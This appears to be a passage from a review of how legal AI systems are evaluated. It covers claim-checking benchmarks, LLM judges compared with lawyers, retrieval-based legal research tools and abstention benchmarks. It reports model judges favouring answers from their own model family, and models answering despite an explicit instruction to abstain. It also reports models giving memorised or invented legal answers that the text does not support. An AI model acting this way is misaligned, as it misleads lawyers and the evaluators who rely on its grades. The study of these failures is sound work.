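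The table combines the answers of all seven models. Each column shows how they labelled one group of claims.

| Models' answer | Supported claims | Refuted claims | Not-found claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Supported" | 97.8% | 4.3% | 15.4% |
| "Refuted" | 2.0% | 94.3% | 5.4% |
| "Not found" | 0.2% | 1.4% | 79.2% |

Models were much better at detecting that an opinion contradicts a claim than that it contains nothing to support one. To find a contradiction, a model can compare the claim with a specific passage, but it has to check the whole opinion to establish that support is absent. Claims with added precedents were the hardest, with an average accuracy of 72%. Among refuted claims, accuracy was lowest (86%) when the claim confused the majority with a dissent.

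Overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 97%, but the models differed far more on the errors that matter most. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 48.8% of the not-found claims as supported, while Gemini 3 Flash accepted only 3.7%. Gemini may have done better partly because the material was familiar, since Demir and Canbaz used the same model to extract the examples from briefs and apparently also to write the test claims.

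When Demir and Canbaz read the 27 claims that at least six models got wrong, they found that models often relied on memorised law. One claim described a case as an appeal from a conviction for "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident." The opinion mentions only a violation of Vehicle and Traffic Law § 600(2)(a), the statute covering that offence. The claim is correct, but the benchmark labels it "not found" because the description isn't in the text. The label is strict, since a lawyer would probably accept the claim after looking up the statute. But a model that fills gaps from memory could also approve a rule that is good law in general but was never applied by this court.

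### Language models as graders

Drozdov and colleagues collected 5,369 answers from 13 models, and each question had about nine criteria on average. Grading them took roughly 50,000 verdicts, so they used GPT-5.4 as an LLM judge instead of paying lawyers to give them all. In *LexRubric* (2026), three legal experts graded 50 answers for about $221. Human grading is affordable at that scale, but the cost recurs with every new model.

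Human graders also disagree with one another. In *BenGER* (2026), a study of German law, human scores for the same solution differed by an average of 23.9 points. A single judge with fixed instructions can at least apply one written standard to every answer.

Drozdov and colleagues had three lawyers grade 341 criteria to test whether GPT-5.4 grades as lawyers do. GPT-5.4 matched the lawyers' majority verdict 87.4% of the time, while pairs of lawyers agreed 83.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.715 for GPT-5.4 and 0.644 for the lawyers. The researchers conclude that GPT-5.4 exceeded the human baseline, but the comparison favours GPT-5.4 because a majority verdict is more consistent than one lawyer's. If pairs of lawyers agree 83.4% of the time on pass-or-fail criteria, each lawyer must match the majority about 92% of the time on average, counting their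 own vote. GPT-5.4 was therefore close to a lawyer at grading these criteria, but probably not better.

Other results are similar or somewhat lower. In *LexRubric*, the judge agreed with the experts 79.4% of the time (kappa 0.589). *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collects 13 studies with agreement rates from 66% to 96% and a median of 83%. One medical judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%, so the rate depends heavily on the comparison. It also depends on who the humans are. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026), one judge's scores for a set of summaries correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with experts' scores and almost not at all with crowdworkers'.

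Automated judges can be too strict as well as too lenient. On questions about statutes in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), the judge rejected an answer that humans accepted in 10.8% of cases and accepted one that humans rejected in only 0.9%. Some of the rejected answers were accurate but less specific than the official one. An average error rate doesn't show this difference, which matters if the aim is to keep false claims out of a brief.

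A more serious problem is that a model judge may do well on human writing but badly on model-written text, which is what it is supposed to grade. In *BenGER*, GPT-5.4-mini passed a statistical test for replacing a human grader on solutions written by people but failed it on solutions written by language models. Its correlation with human graders on whether the result was correct fell from 0.76 to 0.62. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), a model's grades were far from those of a Polish exam committee, which warned that the "deceptive fluency" of AI answers could mislead inexperienced lawyers.

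Consistent scores from model judges can also hide real disagreement among human experts. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong and Lertprasertphakorn, 2026) compared 26 model judges with three human examiners on Thai bar exam essays. Two examiners gave 6 to 8 points to answers that reached the right result but left out a decisive statute, while the third gave them 1 or 2. Most of the models scored near the majority, and none consistently reproduced the minority view. A lawyer could reasonably take that view, because a conclusion is of little use in court without the authority for it.

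A single model can also be inconsistent. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) found that older models such as GPT-4o sometimes gave different answers about who should win a case when asked the identical question again, even at the most repeatable setting. Using several models as judges may help. *GPBam* (2026) cites a study of German exam scripts in which pooling three models raised agreement with expert marks by up to 0.15 over the best single model, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Clearer instructions do not necessarily help, since in *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) they made model judges agree more with each other but not more with people.

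### Favouritism and memorised answers

A model used as a judge may also favor answers from its own developer's models. High scores alone do not prove this, because those answers may be better. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) therefore had both humans and models grade nine models' answers to 596 general prompts. It estimated how a judge's score rises with the human score, then measured any extra points the judge gave to its own answers and to those of related models.

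GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and the GPT and Claude judges favoured models from their own families. The bias was small, but it was about as large as a 0.02-point difference between those two models, enough to change which one ranks first. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers more harshly.

Drozdov and colleagues report that the judge models in their legal test did not favour models from their own provider, because each judge agreed least with the lawyers about those models. But a judge that was too lenient with those models would also disagree with the lawyers, so low agreement does not rule out favouritism. The researchers would need to check whether the disagreements favoured the related models.

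A judge's memorised knowledge can also override the answer key. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers to general questions with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade only by the reference. On a set of science questions with randomly swapped answers, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and it often rejected answers that matched the new reference. The problem almost disappeared when the swapped reference matched the judge's own answer, so the judges could follow the instruction.

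GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, so newer judge models may be much less vulnerable. The weakness could still appear in legal work, because a judge model that has memorized the old version of an amended statute might mark a correct answer wrong or accept an outdated one.

### Grading smaller legal points

Enguehard and colleagues, who worked at the legal software company Robin AI and at Amazon Web Services, tried to make judges grade more as lawyers do. Four lawyers described how they review a colleague's work. They go through the assertions one by one, check each against the document, decide whether it is relevant and look for anything missing. The researchers had a model do the same with what they call Legal Data Points, labelling each one correct, incorrect, irrelevant or missing. Three scores follow:

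Correctness = correct / (correct + incorrect)

Precision = correct / (correct + irrelevant)

Recall = correct / (correct + missing)

In the Reyes example, correctness is 3/4. If the judge lists the omitted 14-day rule as missing, recall is also 3/4. Precision is 100% because nothing in the summary is irrelevant. These formulas count every point equally, so a wrong conclusion lowers the score no more than a wrong date unless the user adds weights.

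On a public set of contract questions, the method's correctness scores correlated at 0.70 with lawyers' scores, compared with 0.02 for a standard LLM judge that graded whole answers. On Robin AI's own contracts, the figures were 0.26 and 0.08. The public set included 20 answers that the researchers had deliberately made wrong or partly wrong, which probably made the errors easier to detect. The judge and the model that wrote the answers were two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so family bias could have affected the scores.

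Splitting answers into separate points also helped the lawyers agree with one another. Their agreement on correctness rose from 77% with a five-point scale to 88% with split answers. Agreement on relevance barely changed, from 53% to 54%, because lawyers still differed about what a client needs to know.

Enguehard and colleagues suggest automatically clearing high-scoring answers so that lawyers review only the rest. They estimate that this would save up to 50% of review time on Robin AI's contracts and 30% on the public set. The method tracked lawyers' correctness scores less closely on Robin AI's contracts, where the estimated saving is larger, so a firm would need to check a sample of the cleared answers before relying on the method.

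## What retrieving documents fixes and what it leaves

Much legal work starts without the source a lawyer needs to check a claim. Legal research tools look for sources using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They search a document collection and pass what they find to a language model, which writes an answer with citations. The model can then cite a real document instead of inventing a citation. But the search may return the wrong document, and the model may misread a document or answer even when the search has found nothing useful.

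### From the question to the cited answer

A provider splits its opinions, statutes and commentary into passages, often of a few hundred words. When a lawyer asks a question, the software ranks the passages by how well they match it. A keyword search looks for shared words. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the model can match a question about being "fired" to a passage about "termination of employment". The software adds the top-ranked passages to the prompt, and the language model writes an answer from them.

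Any of these steps can fail. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from tools sold by LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate American legal research.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The search misses the right document | Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a definition of "moral turpitude", an unrelated term |
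| The document does not apply | Asked about a deadline in bankruptcy court, Lexis+ AI cited a case about deadlines in tax court |
| The model misreads the document | Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' rights to content in the game *Second Life*, when the court was only describing the defendant's announcement |
| No relevant document exists, but the tool answers | Asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI offered a real case by another judge |

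Outdated authority is a particular problem in law. An opinion stays in the database after a later court overrules it, and its wording may match the question better than the later opinion's. Even checking that the cited case is still valid can miss the error. In one answer on abortion law, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard and cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned. But the tool relied on that opinion's description of an earlier case, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022.

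### Models without retrieval

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested how well language models could recall case law without searching. They sampled 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the US federal courts and asked questions such as who wrote the opinion, whether the court affirmed the lower court's decision, and whether two cases agree. On questions with a checkable answer, GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 did so 88% of the time. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 fell in between.

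These models are long out of date, but the pattern of errors fits the argument that models are least reliable on rarely mentioned facts. The models did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on trial court cases. Every model except Llama 2 made far fewer errors on the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court cases.

Dahl and colleagues counted an abstention as a non-hallucination, so a model could have lowered its hallucination rate by declining to answer. Abstention rates were at or near zero on most tasks. The main exceptions were citations and quotations, where the rate depended heavily on the prompt. When asked for a quotation from an appeals court opinion, GPT-4 declined 99.9% of the time, but only 36% of the time when the prompt also contained three sample questions with answers, none of which was a refusal. With the same samples added, GPT-3.5's abstention rate fell from 100% to zero.

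The 58% to 88% range comes from prompts that included samples. Without samples, the rates were lower, largely because the models abstained more. This makes it more plausible that the three-ply test's prompt, whose only worked example was a complete argument, pushed some models towards arguing.

### Commercial tools in 2024

By early 2024, vendors were presenting retrieval as the solution to hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations," and a Thomson Reuters executive said RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in Westlaw's tool. Magesh and colleagues tested these claims between March and May 2024. They wrote or collected 202 questions, registered them publicly before the test, entered them by hand into three products and graded the answers themselves. A separate grader agreed with their labels on 85.4% of a sample.

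They put each response in one of three groups:

- An accurate response is correct and cites authority that supports it.
- An incomplete response is a refusal, an irrelevant reply, or a correct answer without citations for its key points.
- A hallucinated response contains a false statement or cites a source that does not support the point.

This definition of hallucination is broad enough to include misreading a real case or repeating one that has been overruled. Refusals count as incomplete responses, so a tool can lower its hallucination rate by refusing more often. The last column of the table therefore leaves out incomplete responses.

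| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 19% | 62% | about 19% | about 50% |

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on almost as small a share of all queries as Lexis+ AI, but it gave far fewer complete answers, and about half of those contained hallucinations. It searches only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, so it often had nothing to answer from, but its refusals did not make its remaining answers reliable. Westlaw's high hallucination rate may partly reflect the length of its answers, which averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI. A longer answer has more statements that could be false.

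All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without retrieving documents. However, the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary," which probably made it abstain less often and made retrieval look somewhat more helpful than it was.

The researchers compared the retrieved documents with the answers to find what caused the hallucinations. The next table shows the share of each tool's hallucinated responses that involved each cause. Some responses had several causes.

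| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The authority did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model made a reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model accepted the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Westlaw's tool often found relevant documents but misread them, several times stating the opposite of what the court had held. Better search would not have prevented those errors. The tool also sometimes made a statement based on an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software removes citations to cases that Westlaw has flagged as overruled but keeps the statements that depend on them. If so, removing the citations made the errors harder to spot.

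Part of the disagreement with the vendors is about what "hallucination" means. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use it only for invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another used it for plausible answers that are "completely false." LexisNexis's claim is defensible in the narrowest sense, because its links open real documents, but this is little help to a lawyer if the document does not support the point.

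Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that they chose challenging questions and that their figures do not estimate the error rate in everyday use. Only the vendors know what lawyers ask these tools. But the test still refutes the claim that retrieval had eliminated the problem, as it was meant to.

The figures also describe products that have since changed, and Lexis+ AI's responses were already changing during the study. Magesh and colleagues did not test Harvey or Vincent AI, two newer competitors whose makers restricted access even more tightly, and they did not assess how well CoCounsel drafts legal memoranda. The two 2026 studies described next used systems that the researchers built themselves, so neither measures the current version of any of these products.

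### Is the search or the model at fault?

In *Legal RAG Bench*, Butler and Butler (2026) tried to separate the effect of the search from that of the language model. They split a guide to criminal law in Victoria, Australia, into 4,876 passages and wrote 100 questions, each meant to depend on a single passage. They worded the questions as differently from the passages as they could, so that matching words would not be enough to find the right passage. They then tested every combination of three embedding models and two language models, with GPT-5.2 as the judge.

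An answer counted as correct if it contained everything in the reference answer, and as grounded if the retrieved passages supported it, even if those passages were irrelevant. This makes "grounded" close to "faithful", whereas Magesh and colleagues also required the cited authority to be good law.

| Embedding model | Found the right passage | Correct: Gemini 3.1 Pro / GPT-5.2 | Grounded: Gemini 3.1 Pro / GPT-5.2 |
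|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 86% | 95% / 93% | 95% / 97% |
| OpenAI Text Embedding 3 Large | 52% | 77% / 76% | 96% / 87% |
| Google Gemini Embedding 001 | 53% | 75% / 73% | 92% / 82% |

Switching the embedding model changed correctness by about 20 points, while switching the language model changed it by one or two. The systems also answered many questions correctly without the passage the researchers marked as the right one, presumably because other passages covered the same point.

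Butler and Butler founded Isaacus, the company that makes Kanon 2 Embedder and sponsored the benchmark. They disclose this and have released their data and code, so others can check the result. Until someone does, the size of Kanon's lead is less certain than the general point that a missed passage often leads to a wrong answer.

The embedding model's effect on faithfulness depended on the language model. GPT-5.2 gave 3 ungrounded answers with Kanon, but 13 and 18 with the other two embedding models. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 5, 4 and 8, respectively. When the search did badly, GPT-5.2 was more likely to make unsupported statements, while Gemini mostly used only the passages it had.

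Butler and Butler conclude that retrieval failures cause most hallucinations in commercial legal RAG systems, but their results support a narrower claim. If both language models had given ungrounded answers at the same rate throughout as they did with Kanon, there would have been 24 such answers instead of 51. The weaker searches account for about half of the 51, almost all from GPT-5.2. Retrieval failures may also explain some of the other 24, since Kanon missed the relevant passage on 14% of questions. The test covered only two language models and no commercial system.

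The benchmark also does not measure abstention. If the search misses the relevant passage, the model may reply that its sources do not answer the question. That reply is not correct by the benchmark's definition, but it is probably grounded, so it would count as a "retrieval error". A confident wrong answer based on an irrelevant passage would get the same label, although it is much more dangerous to a lawyer.

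The language models misread far less here than Westlaw's tool did in 2024. Newer models probably read more accurately, but the task was also easier. Each question could be answered from one passage of a single up-to-date guide, so the models did not have to decide which of several courts had final authority.

### Eight systems on European law

A larger test found more errors. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) combined each of two search methods, BM25 (a standard keyword search) and E5 (an embedding model), with four language models. The eight systems answered 149 questions in English about the GDPR and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code. Six of the systems also answered 142 new questions written by an outside legal expert, half on each law.

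The researchers split each answer into claims and counted the answer as hallucinated if any claim was unsupported or contradicted. The table shows the share of hallucinated answers for the six systems that were given both tests.

| System | GDPR, benchmark | GDPR, expert's questions | Civil code, benchmark | Civil code, expert's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 20.1% | 22.5% | 8.3% | 33.8% |
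| E5 + GPT-5 | 36.2% | 18.3% | 22.0% | 25.4% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 30.9% | 18.3% | 15.5% | 9.9% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 20.1% | 4.2% | 9.5% | 8.5% |
| BM25 + Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 42.3% | 45.8% | 40.8% |
| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3% | 25.4% | 32.1% | 33.8% |

Most answers with hallucinations contained only one hallucinated claim. With BM25 retrieval, GPT-5 made about 18 claims per GDPR answer on the benchmark. Only 1.5% of those claims were hallucinated, but a fifth of the answers contained at least one. A low error rate per claim can therefore still leave a lawyer with a lot of checking, because nothing marks which of the 18 claims is false. A few answers were much worse, including one by GPT-5 with E5 retrieval that contained nine hallucinated claims.

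The table only partly supports Das and colleagues' report that the expert's questions confirmed the ranking of the systems. Llama generally did worst on both sets. However, BM25 with GPT-5 had the lowest rate on the civil code benchmark but tied for fourth of six on the expert's civil code questions, at four times its benchmark rate. A law firm that chose this system for its benchmark score could have been badly misled.

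The study also reports a strict rate, which counts only contradicted claims. For several systems it is higher than the ordinary rate, which should be impossible because every contradicted claim is also a hallucinated one. On the expert's GDPR questions, E5 with GPT-4 has an ordinary rate of 4.2% and a strict rate of 18.3%. The two rates probably compare the claims with different texts, perhaps the retrieved passages for the ordinary rate and the correct answer for the strict one. If so, GPT-4 mostly stayed faithful to its passages but contradicted the correct answer in nearly a fifth of its responses, as expected if some of the passages were wrong for the question. GPT-5 with the same search had a higher ordinary rate (18.3%) but a lower strict rate (12.7%).

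Some questions contained a false premise. One asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, though it has no such requirement. BM25 with GPT-5 made no errors on the benchmark's 13 false-premise questions, but on the expert's, it hallucinated in 31% of its answers about the GDPR and 32% of those about the civil code. The benchmark had too few such questions to reveal this weakness. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool had often corrected false premises in 2024, so retrieval does not make this failure inevitable.

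The researchers also labelled the benchmark questions by the kind of person likely to ask them. They report that questions typical of legal experts generally produced fewer hallucinations, perhaps because they were more precise. On the civil code, however, the pattern depended on the system. BM25 with Llama hallucinated in 26% of its answers to experts' questions and 80% of its answers to citizens' questions, but E5 with Llama did so in 36% and 23%. BM25 with GPT-5 also did worse on experts' questions, at 12% against 3%. The results do not show that questions from people without legal training are harder in general. The benchmark questions were also neater than a real litigant's account would be.

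GPT-5 was the newest model in the study, so current systems may do better. The study does not report how often the systems declined to answer.

### Supplying the right statute by hand

If researchers choose the legal text themselves, any remaining errors cannot come from the search. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) did this with 21 questions from the exam's essay section. Three models, all now old, answered each question under three conditions: with no added material, with sample answers to other questions, and with both sample answers and the relevant statutes, which a legally trained researcher had selected.

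A law graduate then checked every reference to a statute or precedent. A reference counted as hallucinated if it did not match a real law or case, or if its quotation contradicted the original.

| Model | Question alone | With sample answers | With sample answers and statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.7% | 30.8% | 22.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14.6% | 17.6% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 11.5% | 10.2% |

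The last two columns are the fairer comparison, because they differ only in whether the model had the statutes. With the statutes, Claude 3 Opus's false references fell from 53 to 18 across its 21 essays, and o3's fell from 177 to 126, which still left six per essay. GPT-4o made 16 false references without the statutes and 17 with them.

Many of the remaining errors probably involved precedents, which the researchers did not supply. Across all conditions, 66.9% of references to precedents were false, compared with 14.8% of those to statutes. Retrieval can help only with the kinds of source it retrieves, so a tool that finds the right statute may still cite invented cases.

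The essays still scored low when the models had the right text. With it, Claude 3 Opus's average score rose from 30.4 to 37.1 out of 100, and o3's rose from 29.4 to only 30.5. Among the essays they commented on, examiners criticised weak application of the law to the facts in 28% of those written with the statutes and 31% of those written with only the sample answers.

### When the passages do not contain the answer

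A retrieved passage can be relevant without answering the question. Suppose a tenant asks how many days a landlord has to repair a boiler, and the search returns a rule that the landlord must have "reasonable time". The rule doesn't specify a number of days, so any number the model gives has to come from somewhere else.

Joren and Zhang (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, sorted general questions by whether the retrieved text contained enough information to answer them. Large models of the time, such as GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5, did very well when the text was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it was not. Smaller models often hallucinated or abstained even when the text was sufficient. A model that uses its sources better is therefore not necessarily better at noticing when they are inadequate.

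To help decide when a model should abstain, the researchers also checked whether the retrieved text was enough to answer the question. Among the questions that Gemini, GPT and Gemma models answered, this raised the share they got right by 2% to 10%. That share excludes the questions a model declined, so by itself it does not show how many correct answers the method withheld.

Searching can make models less likely to abstain. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave nine models 1,188 general questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions were about the future, had a false premise, or left out necessary information. For example, "What is the capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the American state. With a search tool, the models' average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but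 their reported rate of correct abstention on unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%.

Much of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models averaged 52.7% without search and 50.2% with it. For most models, then, search improved accuracy a lot and worsened abstention slightly. But abstention could worsen further with more searching. When Xie and colleagues let OpenAI's o4-mini search more times per question, its accuracy levelled off after about seven searches, while its abstention kept getting worse.

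The content of the retrieved documents made a much larger difference. On unanswerable questions, the models abstained 89% to 99% of the time when all the relevant documents indicated that there was no answer, but only 16% to 20% of the time when all of them seemed to support one. The researchers did not assign the documents at random, so some of this gap may exist because certain questions are more obviously unanswerable. Adding ten artificial documents for each question, all indicating that it had no answer, raised abstention by only 3.6 points, possibly because the search ranked them too low.

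This could be a serious problem in law. Courts publish opinions on the questions they decide, and only occasionally mention that nobody has decided a question. A search on an undecided point will therefore mostly return opinions on related points, which can look like support for an answer. The study did not include legal research questions, so the size of the effect in law is unknown.

GPT-4o-mini became less likely to abstain after a series of answerable questions in the same conversation. A lawyer who has just received several good answers may therefore be more likely to get an unsupported one when the next question has no answer.

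Simple changes to the prompt restored some abstention. Telling six of the models that they could abstain raised their average abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered their accuracy on answerable ones from 71.4% to 69.9%. The loss of accuracy varied widely between models. Qwen3-235B's rate of correct abstention rose 16 points with no loss of accuracy, while Llama 3.3 70B's rose 17 points but its accuracy fell by more than five.

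## Measuring abstention

A model that replies "I don't know" to everything abstains on 100% of unanswerable questions, so a test that reported only this rate would rank it first. Many tests also report accuracy on answerable questions, but they often draw the two groups of questions from different sources. If the answerable questions are about famous cases and the unanswerable ones are about obscure statutes, a model could do well on both by answering only when the subject is familiar, without checking whether its documents contain the answer.

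Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that built the three-ply test, removed this shortcut in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*. Their benchmark, PFaithBench, asks every question twice, once with a context that contains the answer and once with a nearly identical context that does not. A good model answers in the first case and abstains in the second.

### One question, two contexts

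In one pair, the question is when Massachusetts first required children to go to school. The sufficient context is a short passage on private schooling, which mentions that compulsory education began in Massachusetts in 1852. The insufficient context is the same passage without the place and the date. It still cites four Supreme Court cases with their years, so a model could wrongly answer with one of those. Under the prompt's instructions, the model should use only the passage and reply "I don't know" if the passage is not enough.

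An LLM judge then labels each response as correct (C), wrong (W) or an abstention (IDK). In the formulas below, y⁺ is the response to the sufficient context, y⁻ is the response to the insufficient one, and P is the share of pairs.

- Over-answering = P(y⁻ is C or W)
- Over-abstention = P(y⁺ is IDK)
- Leakage = P(y⁻ is C)
- Abstention accuracy = P(y⁻ is IDK)
- Decision accuracy = P(y⁺ is C or W, and y⁻ is IDK)
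- Strict accuracy = P(y⁺ is C, and y⁻ is IDK)

Leakage is over-answering that happens to be correct, such as answering "1852" when the passage no longer gives the date. It is called leakage because the answer probably came from the model's memorised knowledge rather than the passage. Decision accuracy measures how often the model answers or abstains when it should, even if the answer is wrong. Strict accuracy also requires the answer to be correct.

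Here is an invented example with 100 pairs and two models.

| With the sufficient context | With the insufficient context | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Abstains | 50 | 15 |
| Wrong answer | Abstains | 6 | 5 |
| Abstains | Abstains | 4 | 40 |
| Any answer | Correct answer | 12 | 12 |
| Any answer | Wrong answer | 28 | 28 |

Both models abstain on 60 of the 100 insufficient contexts, an abstention accuracy of 60%. They also have the same rates of over-answering (40%) and leakage (12%). But they differ on the paired measures: Model A has a decision accuracy of 56% and a strict accuracy of 50%, while Model B has 20% and 15%. Model B abstains on 40 questions whether or not the passage contains the answer, so two-thirds of its correct abstentions are no evidence that it detected that the answer was missing. A model that always abstained would have an abstention accuracy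 of 100% but score zero on both paired measures, and a model that always answered would score zero on all three.

This happened with two of Meta's Llama models. Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B both abstained correctly on about 51% of insufficient contexts, but the 1B model also abstained on 39% of sufficient ones, compared with 9% for the 8B model. Strict accuracy was 5.8% for the 1B model and 33.4% for the 8B model.

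Llama-3.2-1B, the smaller model, must also have got about 11% of the pairs backwards, abstaining when it had the answer and answering when it did not. Its scores for over-answering, over-abstention and decision accuracy add up to 111%, and only these backwards pairs count towards two of the measures. Some of these reversals are due to chance, because the researchers ran the models at a setting that lets their output vary.

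### How 39 models did

Zhang, Peng and colleagues began with 1,000 examples of each of three kinds of question. For questions that require combining several documents, they replaced one essential document with an irrelevant one. For questions about a single passage, a language model rewrote the passage to remove the answer, and two postgraduate students checked that the new version no longer supported it. They kept 762 questions. The third kind came from a dataset that has a true passage and a deliberately false one for each question. Rewriting and checking left 791 questions, each supplying two pairs, one for each passage. In total there were 3,344 pairs.

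The team tested 27 open models with up to 70 billion parameters, the newest from April 2026. Twelve were tested both with and without their built-in reasoning mode, giving 39 entries. The table averages each model's scores over the four sets of pairs.

| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Decision accuracy | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 48.8% | 39.1% | 23.3% | 5.8% |
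| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7% | 8.7% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.2% | 9.8% | 62.3% | 50.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 12.2% | 48.4% | 41.7% | 32.4% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 16.9% | 18.1% | 66.8% | 55.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.0% | 7.5% | 69.9% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 17.3% | 8.6% | 74.7% | 64.4% |

The paper reports that over-answering was the more common error for 35 of the 39 models. Its averages show 34, which does not change the conclusion. The prompt told every model to abstain when the passage was insufficient, so these models were breaking an explicit instruction when they over-answered, as most models did in the three-ply test.

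Olmo-3-7B had the highest abstention accuracy, at 87.8%, but it also declined almost half of the questions it could have answered from the passage. Its strict accuracy was slightly lower than that of Llama-3.1-8B, which more often answered questions it should have declined.

Even the best entry, Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning, failed on more than a third of the pairs, partly because of the false passages, which make up a quarter of the average. With true passages, Llama-3.1-70B answered 85% of the questions correctly. With false ones, it gave the passage's answer only 30% of the time, abstained 19% of the time and gave another answer 51% of the time, presumably often the one it had memorised. A lawyer might be glad if a model declined to repeat a false statement, but the benchmark counts that as over-abstention.

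Models usually over-answered most on the questions that needed several documents. Some of those contexts may still have been sufficient after the swap, because the remaining documents can hint at the answer. All 1,000 of these multi-document examples stayed in the benchmark, whereas the students rejected more than a fifth of the rewritten passages.

### Right answers without support

Every model leaked to some extent, and within most families the larger models leaked more. That fits Fouilhé and colleagues' finding that larger models rely more on memory. Part of the difference also arises because a larger model knows more, so more of its unsupported answers will be right.

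The Llama models over-answered on 36.4% of pairs on average and gave the true answer on 14.7%, so about 40% of their unsupported answers were correct. For the Qwen3.5 models with reasoning, the share was about 15%. Leakage is therefore a poor measure of how often a model uses its memory. A model that recalls an outdated deadline has relied on memory as much as one that recalls the current deadline, but only the current deadline counts as leakage. Leakage can also include lucky guesses from what is left of the passage.

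In legal work, a leaked answer can be a problem even when it is true. If a lawyer asks what a contract says about notice and the model supplies the usual 30 days without relying on the contract, the lawyer has learned nothing about that contract. Leaked answers are also hardest to doubt when they are typical.

PFaithBench contains no legal tasks. Each of its insufficient contexts lacks one identifiable fact. Insufficient contexts in law are usually less clear-cut, because deciding whether several related opinions settle a point takes legal judgement. The models could over-answer more or less often on legal material. The benchmark also leaves out the commercial models that most lawyers use.

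### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning mode made over-answering worse in ten of the twelve Qwen models that Zhang, Peng and colleagues ran with the mode both off and on, although a model that reasons step by step might be expected to notice that something is missing. The table shows results for five of the twelve, first with the mode off and then with it on.

| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Decision accuracy |
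|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.4% → 41.2% | 26.6% → 6.2% | 57.6% → 54.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.8% → 56.4% | 8.1% → 4.0% | 59.5% → 40.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.1% → 17.3% | 5.6% → 8.6% | 62.9% → 74.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 30.4% → 53.5% | 5.6% → 3.4% | 64.5% → 43.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27.9% → 56.6% | 6.4% → 2.1% | 66.3% → 41.7% |

Over-abstention fell in all ten, so reasoning did recover some answers that the models had been withholding. But unsupported answers usually rose by much more. Qwen3.6-27B withheld about 4 fewer answers per hundred sufficient contexts and gave about 29 more unsupported ones per hundred insufficient contexts. The two changes were closest in size for Qwen3-4B, which is not in the table, with about 14 fewer withheld answers and 15 more unsupported ones.

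Qwen3.5-9B is the exception. Its over-answering fell by almost half, and its decision accuracy was the highest in the evaluation. Qwen3.5-2B also improved, but only by a point. Neither size nor family explains the 9B result, because over-answering rose by more than 20 points in both the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5. The sample is too large for the result to be chance. Whatever the cause, it shows that a reasoning model does not have to over-answer more.

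The prompt told every model to work step by step before answering, so the runs with the reasoning mode off included some reasoning too. The results therefore concern the reasoning mode that developers train into a model, and are weak evidence about whether reasoning is harmful in itself.

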